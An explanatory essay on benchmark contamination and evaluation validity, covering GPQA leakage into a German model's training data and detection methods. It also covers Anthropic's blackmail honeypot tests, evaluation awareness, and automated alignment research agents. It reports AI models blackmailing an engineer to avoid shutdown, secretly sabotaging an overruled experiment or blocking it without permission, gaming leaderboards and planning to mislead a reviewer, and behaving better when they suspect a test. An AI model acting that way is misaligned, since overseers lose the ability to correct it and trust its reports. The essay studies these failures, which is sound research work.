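This is weaker evidence for memorisation than the unfinished problems are. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model. Exact answers to the arithmetic problems were so rare that the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, whereas the rewards on MATH were all or nothing. Random rewards could also have failed on arithmetic because the model was unsure of its answers, and its confidence on MATH may or may not have come from memory. Training with random rewards and then testing on new competition problems would have been a closer comparison. Still, anyone who judged these training methods by Qwen's MATH scores alone would have concluded that random rewards teach mathematics.

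### Reworded GPQA questions in a training dataset

Asking a model to finish a problem shows that it was trained on the problem only if the training data contained the original wording. Soofi S, an open German and English language model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies, was trained on paraphrases and translations of GPQA questions. The consortium's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), confirms this.

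The consortium had prepared a dataset, QA-base, that was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training questions from 25 public suites, in English and German. GPQA has no training questions, but all of its test questions are in a single file that is labeled "train" by default on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it. The consortium's program selected data by label, so it included the whole test, including GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers usually report. The same mistake brought in TruthfulQA and two other suites, but the consortium did not use those three to evaluate Soofi S.

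Outsiders found the questions by reading QA-base, which the consortium had published. The developers had tracked the model's scores throughout training without noticing the contamination. During the phase that included QA-base, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. This 11-point rise looked normal because the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same phase and the score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for that phase.

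Nobody has trained Soofi S without the GPQA questions, so the size of the inflation is unknown. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Its lead on the English average was 0.6 points after the developers removed GPQA from that average. This comparison is suggestive but weak, because Soofi S also leads by 7.5 points on English mathematics, and a score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

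Yang, Chiang and colleagues found in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) that training on paraphrased test questions can greatly raise scores. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on reworded test questions, its score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on the school mathematics suite GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. This was an extreme test, because the model was fine-tuned only on the reworded questions, and 16 times over in the case of MMLU. Still, the results differ sharply from those of the planted-MATH experiment, where a change of wording eliminated the advantage. Llama 2 13B has nearly 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in that experiment, and it could evidently recognise the same question in different words.

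The consortium removed the affected items from QA-base, dropped GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models it compared. It also withdrew a group of "held-out" suites from the first version of the report because the group included GPQA. It will take questions for future training only from an approved list of genuine training sets, and will search the final data for word sequences that also occur in its tests.

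The approved list addresses the cause. The word-sequence search probably would not have caught these questions, because they were paraphrases and machine translations. A canary string, a marker that some test builders put in their files, would not normally survive rewording either. Even without the mistake, QA-base would have trained the model on questions much like those in common tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that such training can distort comparisons between models.

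The Decoder reports that Ellamind, an AI company, confirmed the overall results on private questions. Ellamind belongs to the consortium, so this is not an outside check. Project members also presented the episode as evidence that openness works. That argument is reasonable, because if the dataset had been secret, the only visible sign would have been an ordinary-looking rise in a score.

### One paraphrase, three filters

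Developers have three main decontamination methods for catching such questions before training. Yang and colleagues compared them, and one of their examples shows how each works. The MATH test includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and MATH's own training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

Word-sequence matching cuts each test question into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and searches the training data for any of them. It misses the paraphrase because the longest run these two questions share is "How many". The rule OpenAI used for GPT-4, which looked for 50 shared characters, would also miss it, since the questions share at most ten characters in a row. Shorter runs do not solve the problem. Matching two words would flag every question beginning "How many". Matching eight would flag a question about three-digit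 multiples of 13, which has a different answer, and still miss the paraphrase, even though its answer is the same as the test question's.

**Matching by embedding.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A small language model computes one for each test question and each training item, and the program compares them by the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

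Texts with similar meanings score close to 1, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. The two questions about 11 should score high, but the question about 13 probably would too. A threshold high enough to keep the question about 13 may also let the paraphrase through. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited all subjects. At 0.8, the filter could work for abstract algebra but had difficulty detecting reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, it wrongly flagged many algebra questions. The filter could also miss a German version of the question about 11 if the embedding model knew only English.

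**Asking a model to judge pairs.** For each test question, a program uses embeddings to find the most similar training items, then asks a strong language model whether each one is the same question. Yang and colleagues used this method to find the pair about 11, one of 79 such cases between MATH's training and test sets. But the model can judge only the items the search returns, and some scans returned just one per test question. If that item had been a question about multiples of 13, the method would have missed the paraphrase.

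The table gives each method's range of F1 scores across three MMLU subjects. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the true matches and flags few false ones.

| Method | Exact copy | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word match | 0.816–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding, English model | 0.980–0.995 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embedding, multilingual model | 0.939–1 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
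| Model as judge | 1 | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

The judge is clearly the best of these, but half of the test pairs were true matches and the other half were random questions, which are easy to tell apart. We can therefore learn little from the scores about near misses such as 11 and 13.

Developers also have to decide which near misses to remove. Yang and colleagues found an age puzzle in GSM8K's training set that differs from one in its test set only in names and numbers. They leave open whether this counts as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues gave their judge a broader criterion and found far more matches. The amount of contamination found therefore depends partly on the judge's instructions.

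The other obstacle is computation, because a developer with trillions of tokens would have to compute embeddings for all of them. Yang and colleagues scanned only samples of the largest datasets. In 16 gigabytes of code from a public collection called RedPajama, they found reworded versions of 14 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Smaller fine-tuning datasets take less computation to check and can be more contaminated. In one called MathInstruct, the judge found rewordings of 769 MATH test problems, 15.4% of the test.

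### Detecting exposure afterwards

An outsider without access to the training data can examine only the model. Some methods use the probabilities the model assigns to text. One computes the probability of each token in a test question and looks at the least likely ones. New text usually contains a few words with low probability, so their absence suggests that the model has memorised the question. But the question about multiples of 11 contains no unusual words, so a model could predict its text well without having been trained on it.

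Another method compares the probability a model assigns to a whole test suite in its published order with the probability it assigns to the suite in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order, so testers can calculate the false alarm rate exactly. The method cannot show which questions the model has memorized, and it is unlikely to work if the training data contained the questions in a different order.

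In a recall test, the model has to fill in a missing part of a test question. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried two versions on 513 MMLU questions and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They hid a wrong answer option in one version and the longest word in the question in the other. They counted a question as contaminated if the model reproduced at least half of the words in the option, or the exact missing word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions. They also searched the web for the same questions and found a close match, together with the correct answer, for only 13.8%.

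If both figures are meant to show which questions a model has seen, the two methods disagree on at least 58.7% of the questions, and one of them must be wrong each time. The web search probably misses many questions the model has seen, since it covered only the top five results and could not find paraphrases. The recall test probably flags too many. Its baseline is the chance of picking the right word at random from a whole vocabulary, but a language model can use the context. Most readers could fill the gap in "How many three-digit positive integers are ___ of 11?" without having seen the question. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing the models on new problems, which showed how often they could succeed without exposure.

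Another possible source of error is that Reddy M and Karmakar's software misread DeepSeek-R1's long answers. The model reproduced no hidden option or missing word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. The researchers interpret this as a distinctive form of memory. Misreading is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain why the model answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in another of their experiments, barely better than guessing.

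That other experiment tested for memorization by rewording 100 questions. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on paraphrases and by 7.0 points when the questions described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. But GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, gained 8.9 points on them. With so few questions, differences of this size for a single model could be due to chance. Indirect descriptions may also lower accuracy because they are harder to understand.

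Later training can make contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), most detection results were worse after reinforcement learning than before it. Recall tests also miss cases like Soofi S because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model trained on variations of a test question will not complete the original.

Some researchers have tried to correct a contaminated model's score instead of discarding it, using the fact that the model's answers to a memorised question are unusually alike. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, drew 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a deliberately contaminated version of Llama 2. The answers to leaked questions clustered around the one the model gives at temperature 0, while the answers to other questions spread out. Correction methods try to suppress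 the temperature-0 answer so that the model has to work out another.

Earlier studies judged these methods by whether the model's average score returned to that of a clean model, but the averages can match even when the scores on individual questions don't. Suppose a clean model solves one question 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and the contaminated model, after correction, solves each 50% of the time. Both models average 50%, so the correction looks perfect, although it is 30 points off on each question. When Hou and colleagues compared the models question by question, they found that earlier methods were much less effective than they had seemed when judged by average scores.

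Their own method did best on the new measure, which they also designed. The method lowers the probability of the next memorised token whenever an answer starts to follow the memorised one. Checking whether such a correction has worked requires a clean version of the same model, which most released models don't have.

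## Claude's blackmail tests: training on scenarios like the evaluation

A model may be able to pass a test of conduct without memorising any answers, just by noticing that it is being tested, because it usually already knows which behaviour the testers want. Anthropic ran into this problem when it trained its Claude models on scenarios resembling its own blackmail tests. In May 2026 it published experiments comparing that training with less direct methods.

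### The fictional workplaces

Anthropic introduced its agentic misalignment evaluation in 2025. In each scenario, a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation, where it can read and send email or use other tools without a person approving each step. Testers give the model a strong goal and let it discover an unethical way to achieve that goal. Researchers call this kind of scenario a honeypot.

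In one version, the testers instruct the model to serve American interests. The model learns from the company's email that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it with senior managers' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair or let the shutdown go ahead. One model that chose blackmail reasoned that it could no longer serve American interests once the company decommissioned it.

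Anthropic later added scenarios in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other companies' models regularly behaved unethically in these scenarios too, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for a model released in September 2025.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose of the blackmail exercise was to have vivid results to show policymakers. Anthropic had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use. These scenarios aren't a random sample of the situations AI agents meet at work, so a 22% rate of misconduct on the tests doesn't mean that a deployed model would misbehave 22% of the time. The tests can show whether a model keeps to its principles under pressure, and whether one model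 does so more reliably than another.

### Training on close copies of the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when testers gave it a name other than Claude.

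The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts (about 30 million tokens), after a judge model had checked that the assistant resisted temptation in every one. The average rate of misconduct across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

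The team then improved the answers by generating them with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it spent more effort explaining its ethical obligations. Training on the new transcripts cut misconduct to about 3%. The advantage remained when the team reduced every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so it did not come from having more examples. With about 85 million tokens of this data, misconduct fell to about 1%.

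Anthropic also ran a broader alignment assessment, in which an AI auditor tests the model in many different situations. Training on the honeypot copies did not reduce misconduct in that assessment.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct on honeypots | Broader assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% | – |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% | – |
| Similar scenarios, better reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% | no improvement |
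| Similar scenarios, better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% | no improvement |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% | improved |

Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would conclude that misconduct had fallen by more than 90%. But whatever made the model willing to blackmail Kyle might still be there, and the test that revealed it would now rarely detect it.

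The team thinks developers can sensibly train directly on a problem when it is one particular trick for getting round a model's safety rules, but they regarded the blackmail as a symptom of a much wider fault.

### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

The last row of the table describes a dataset that the team calls "difficult advice". In these conversations, the user faces an ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. The problem is usually a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight.

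In a published example, a security architect at an electricity grid complains that attackers move faster than the staff who must approve any large defensive action. The architect asks how much of the network an automated system should be allowed to affect without their approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and it has no tools to misuse.

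Three million tokens of such conversations reduced misconduct on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot copies did. The model trained on the conversations also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misconduct on the honeypots was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so unfamiliar scenarios alone were evidently not enough.

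Other training material that did not resemble the evaluation also helped. The team trained models on a large collection of documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AI characters behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they took ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests and added varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model did not need. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster during reinforcement learning, although the users' requests were unchanged.

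### Why unlike training data gives stronger evidence

Suppose a model stops blackmailing Kyle after new training. It may have become more principled in general, or it may have learned to refuse only in scenarios like this one. Suppose also that a tester considers these explanations equally likely beforehand.

If the training used close copies of the test, both explanations predict the improvement, each with a probability of perhaps 90%. Seeing the improvement then gives the tester no reason to prefer either, and the odds stay even. If the training consisted of advice to users, the general explanation still predicts improvement with a probability of 90%, but the narrow one gives it perhaps 10%, because the training contained nothing that looked like the test. After seeing the improvement, the tester should put the probability of the general explanation at

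(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, or 90%.

The real contrast is less sharp because the advice data was somewhat related to the honeypots. The team generated it from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own ends. They also used the honeypots to compare many datasets, which makes the honeypots a validation set. A fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be explained by a lucky choice among datasets, but the chosen recipe may work better on those three tests than on others. The broader assessment is the cleaner check, provided the team did not also use it to choose among datasets. Separate tests for training, selection and final evaluation would remove that doubt.

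Anthropic finished pretraining Claude Sonnet 4 before it published the blackmail scenarios, so the model could not have read about them. Later experiments will lack this protection because the scenarios are now on the internet, along with a lot of discussion about how an AI should respond.

### What Anthropic saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained only two released models on the honeypot copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After this training, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 about 52,000 prompts from the honeypot suite, half of them with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice, both times without extended thinking.

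Those 52,000 prompts are variations on a few basic scenarios, so they provide much less evidence about new situations than their number suggests. Suppose that testers drew three types of scenario at random and the model behaved well in all three. They could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in no more than about 63% of types, since a model that misbehaved in 63% would still behave well in all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Testing more variations on the same three would not change this figure. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from this training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, none of which had received the training.

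Sonnet 4.5 also often remarked that it was probably being tested. This recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version in situations where the model learns that it will be replaced. The model mentioned an evaluation without being asked in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to an evaluation in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

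Anthropic decided not to publish full results on the suite for Haiku 4.5. It explains in the model's system card, in a passage Willison reproduces, that Haiku 4.5 often identified the scenarios as tests. The scenarios were all variants of three basic situations, so Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when it did not say so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

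### How much the awareness mattered

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test may not make the remaining scores reliable, because the model may have suspected a test in those runs too without saying so. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of runs when a model has voiced suspicion in 20%.

Anthropic looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for unspoken awareness of being tested. At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They compared the finished model with a snapshot from early in its post-training. On the honeypots, the features that had strengthened most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text.

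They then suppressed such features. If a feature corresponds to a direction *v*, the researchers can replace *h* with

*h* − α*v*

at every token, where α sets the strength of the change. The model then treats the scenario more as if it were real. This raised misconduct in some settings, mainly by making the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. Even under the least favourable settings, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some of the improvement over those models, but not all of it.

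This is better evidence than counting the model's remarks about being tested, because the researchers changed the model's awareness of the test and observed the effect on its behavior. However, they could suppress only the features they had found. If other features also represented that awareness, the experiment would understate how much it affects behavior.

In a further experiment, Anthropic exaggerated the differences between the new model and its predecessor. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a numerical score. The researchers computed a new score,

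*s*₄.₅ + α(*s*₄.₅ − *s*₄),

where *s*₄.₅ is Sonnet 4.5's score and *s*₄ is Sonnet 4's. At α = 0 this gives ordinary Sonnet 4.5, and at α = 1 it doubles the difference between the two. The exaggerated model called the honeypots tests more often and sooner. In one case it objected that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it, although the ordinary model had treated the situation as real. That may show a suspicion already present in Sonnet 4.5, but the exaggeration could also have created it.

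Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, were more pessimistic in autumn 2025. They argued that awareness seemed to make Sonnet 4.5 appear better behaved in alignment evaluations, and that training on such evaluations was the likely cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, accepts that awareness had some effect but doubts that it was the main reason for the improvement, because the model also improved in tests it could not have told apart from real use. The suppression experiment supports his view when Sonnet 4.5 is compared with earlier Claude models, but it does not make the near-zero rate on the honeypots a reliable estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a situation it believed to be real.

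### Whether the training caused the awareness

There are good reasons to suspect that the honeypot copies contributed to the awareness. Anthropic expected that the awareness was related to extending safety training to behaviours like those in the tests. The awareness grew during training, where the model made similar remarks, mostly in exercises about high-stakes conduct. In one exercise, it wrote that it faced "a decision point designed to test my alignment". If a model behaves better after thinking it is being tested, training that rewards the good behaviour may also make that thought more common.

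But the honeypot copies cannot be the whole explanation. Hobbhahn attributes Sonnet 4.5's awareness mostly to alignment training, yet notes that Claude Opus 4.5 reached similar levels with different training. The UK institute also found that Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate as its predecessors when asked directly whether a situation was a test. The training probably made Sonnet 4.5 quicker to consider that it might be in a test, something earlier models could also recognise when asked.

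OpenAI saw something similar when it trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that scheming in the tests fell about thirtyfold while the models' awareness of their situation increased. Some of that fall may have come from the models getting better at noticing that they were being tested.

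*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026) proposes training models to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. In its experiments, training on documents about such cooperation could close 70% to 100% of the gap between test and deployment behaviour. If this worked reliably, it would matter much less whether models recognise tests. But to check that it has worked, testers need some situations that the model takes to be real, and evaluation awareness is a problem because those are in short supply.

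### Whether to train on the situations that matter most

Keeping dangerous situations out of training protects the test, but it may leave the model unprepared for them. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, recommends training directly on the decisions that developers fear most. In one example, a user argues persuasively that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence people to make the world run better.

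The essay compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three to five prongs may fail on one with two, and the remedy is to show it more unusual forks. By the same reasoning, a developer should not expect a model that has practised only chat and small tasks to make the right decision about escaping human control, because the first real case might be the first one it has seen.

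This argument is strong. Pilots should train for engine failure even if the exam tests it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety in safety training helps, and that Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent because its safety training had hardly covered agentic work.

The honeypot copies were a partial trial of the essay's proposal, and the result was disappointing. Misconduct almost disappeared from the tests that the copies resembled, but results on the broader assessment did not improve. This does not refute the proposal, which calls for more varied decisions, contexts and lengths than Anthropic's copies had. The essay also warns that if the rest of training rewards a model for seeking power, the model may reject a few lessons telling it that it would never do so when it reasons about its goals.

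The two sides disagree more about how to teach a model than about what it should learn. The advice dataset taught Claude about oversight and self-interest, the subjects of the honeypots, but its conversations looked nothing like the honeypots, so the honeypots could still be used as a test. Where no indirect lesson works, it is better to train on the dangerous situation itself and stop treating the matching test as evidence, because a test is easier to replace than a model's good conduct in an emergency.

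Replacing the test may still be hard. The new scenario has to be extreme and unlike anything in training, which is likely to make it seem artificial to the model. Real emergencies can look artificial too, and Anthropic would rather have a model raise doubts about an outlandish but real situation than go along with something harmful.

### What the experiments leave open

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude's Sonnet and Haiku classes, the middle and small sizes. Anthropic applied the methods to every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but it has not systematically studied how the methods work as models get larger. Anthropic wrote the constitution, the training data and the tests, so its results may depend on choices that another company would not make.

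OpenAI got less encouraging results from a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and a second copy on documents about AI systems that choose badly. A third copy got no such documents. All three then had the same training in reasoning, without any safety training.

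On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. When they worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did best, but even the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the subject of alignment more salient to the models, and also raises the possibility that they made the models more aware of tests. Using training data that differs from the test therefore makes an improvement more informative, but does not guarantee one. Anthropic's models may have improved because it used different documents and followed them with other training.

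The honeypots also cover only a few kinds of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), including members of the team that ran the original blackmail tests, searched newer models for other failures. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that it believes will remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and its colleagues have overruled it.

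Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment appeared to succeed but had no effect. None of the Claude models interfered secretly. But Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the original honeypots, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs and told the team it had done so. This is less serious than blackmail or secret sabotage, but the model still overrode the people in charge.

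Opus 4.5's 40% rate over 20 runs is good evidence that the failure exists but poor evidence of how common it is. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61%. The rate is also probably higher than it would be in a scenario written without reference to the model, because Lynch and colleagues had refined this one against a few models, including Opus 4.5. Searching for a scenario that makes a model fail biases the measured rate upwards. Choosing a training method because it makes the model pass has the opposite effect.

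Honeypot tests miss some failures because they occur in ordinary tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to make their work look good, sometimes at the expense of doing it well. A model could do this routinely and still refuse to blackmail Kyle in all 52,000 variations.

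## Automated alignment researchers: separate benchmarks for training, selection and testing

Anthropic used its honeypots both to compare training datasets and to report how well the best one worked. In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic researchers used different tests for these two purposes. The separation mattered more than usual because AI agents did the research and tried about 150 training methods for each problem.

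In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents ten kinds of misconduct to reduce. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is processing). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then tried again, and could learn from the other agents' code and results on a shared leaderboard.

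### Three kinds of test

For each problem, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew each benchmark's name, what it measured and the untrained model's score, but they did not see the test questions. For prompt injection, the benchmarks were Open-Prompt-Injection and two parts of Tensor Trust.

The team kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents, who knew only that it existed. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark was InjecAgent, in which the model works with tools, a setting the other benchmarks did not cover. A hidden benchmark had to use a different domain or new scenarios. It also had to test the same mechanism as those used for optimisation, because a fix for lying under pressure might not stop a model from lying when told to.

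The last test was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to try to provoke misconduct in another. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The team did not use the audit to choose any of the methods in its main experiments.

The team took the leading methods on the leaderboard and picked the one that scored highest on the hidden benchmark to be audited and tried on larger models. Because the hidden benchmark informed this choice, Chen and colleagues describe it as a validation set and the audit as the test.

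Suppose five leading methods would each score 60% on an unlimited supply of hidden questions. The study's benchmarks have about 200 questions on average, so each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will on average be 1.16 standard errors, or about 4 points, too high by chance. The team would pick a method that appears to score about 64% but would be expected to score about 60% on a new test.

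The hidden benchmark is still a fair test of the method that ranked first on the optimised benchmarks, because it did not affect that ranking. The team reports the result of this test separately.

### Keeping the agents away from the questions

In an earlier study from April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents submit answers to two-choice questions as often as they liked and gave them an overall score each time. The agents found that they could work out the correct choice for a question by changing that answer and seeing whether the score rose. They also trained the same model with many random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and kept the luckiest result. The researchers had predicted none of this, and they concluded that their test set had in effect become a validation set.

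In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution test, which used new questions from a different source. Wen and colleagues therefore recommended testing on entirely new datasets.

In the August study, agents submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. A separate evaluator tests the model on the questions and returns only total scores, so an agent cannot change one answer and see how the score changes. The team keeps the hidden data under an operating-system account whose files the agents do not have permission to read.

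Before training starts, a monitoring model reads the agent's code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or text from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code matches the agent's written description. The evaluator scores only the exact code that was approved.

An agent that never sees a benchmark's questions could still overfit to them, because it learns a little about them from every score. Chen and colleagues' claim that such an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" is therefore too strong. Many of these benchmarks are also public, so Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned about them in its own training. One agent planned to put wrong beliefs into its training prompts, noted that a sycophancy benchmark does the same, and thought it could defend the idea to the reviewer if it varied the wording.

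A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including that one. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the team included none of them in its reported results. The check relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that concealed its intentions.

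Keeping questions out of training does little good if agents can still optimise the score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, describes agents whose submissions each received a held-out score on a public leaderboard. One agent decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, because only its best result would count.

### A score that one benchmark can bring to zero

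The agents' target was a single number that combined the optimised benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training has closed:

*c* = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

It then takes the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is

(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃)^(1/3).

Suppose the untrained model scores 40%, 50% and 60% on three benchmarks, and training raises the first two scores to 88% and 90% but leaves the third at 60%. The fractions of the gap to 100% that training closed are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. Their ordinary average is 0.53, but their geometric mean is zero, so an agent gets no credit until its method improves every benchmark.

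However, small changes near zero have a large effect on the geometric mean. If the third score rises from 60% to 64%, its closed fraction is 0.1, and the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 0.4. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a 4-point rise could easily be luck. In the study, one deception method with a barely positive total made the model behave worse in the audit than it had before training.

### Results on the hidden benchmark and the audit

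On the benchmarks they were optimising, the agents closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal) of the gap. These figures are biased upwards because each is the best of 44 to 221 attempts. In the study's comparison with 28 human researchers, the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven problems that the humans worked on. This comparison is also biased in the agents' favour, because it uses their best attempts and the humans could not see a score and try again.

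The hidden benchmarks give cleaner evidence. On all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if training had made no real difference. But some hidden benchmarks were closely related to the optimised ones. For power seeking, the team used unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. As with MuSR, a gain on unseen questions from the same suite doesn't necessarily mean a broader improvement.

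The team also applied its selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden benchmark remained. This suggests that the methods do not depend on quirks of one small model. The hidden benchmark is a less independent test than the audit because the team had used it to help select the methods. The trained models also did better in the audit at both sizes, on almost every problem and conversation length.

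For two problems, the team audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each method. Lower scores are safer.

| Method's rank on the optimised score | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected method, near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

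Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved most of the benefit. Above them, the optimised score kept rising while the audit score hardly changed. The agents may have been learning what the benchmarks reward, but there may also be a limit to how safely small models can behave. Four methods for each problem are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The audit also showed less progress on deception than the optimised benchmarks did. The agents closed 82% of the gap on the optimised benchmarks, while the selected method moved the audit score only about 28% of the way from 7.5 to 1. For prompt injection, the figures were 79% and 86%. The scales differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but a reader who saw only the optimised scores would think the two problems were about equally close to being solved.

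The team had the agents repeat the sycophancy search under a rule that every method be novel. The best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% without the rule, but it did worse in the audit. This was a single run, but it shows that a higher optimised score can come with a worse test result.

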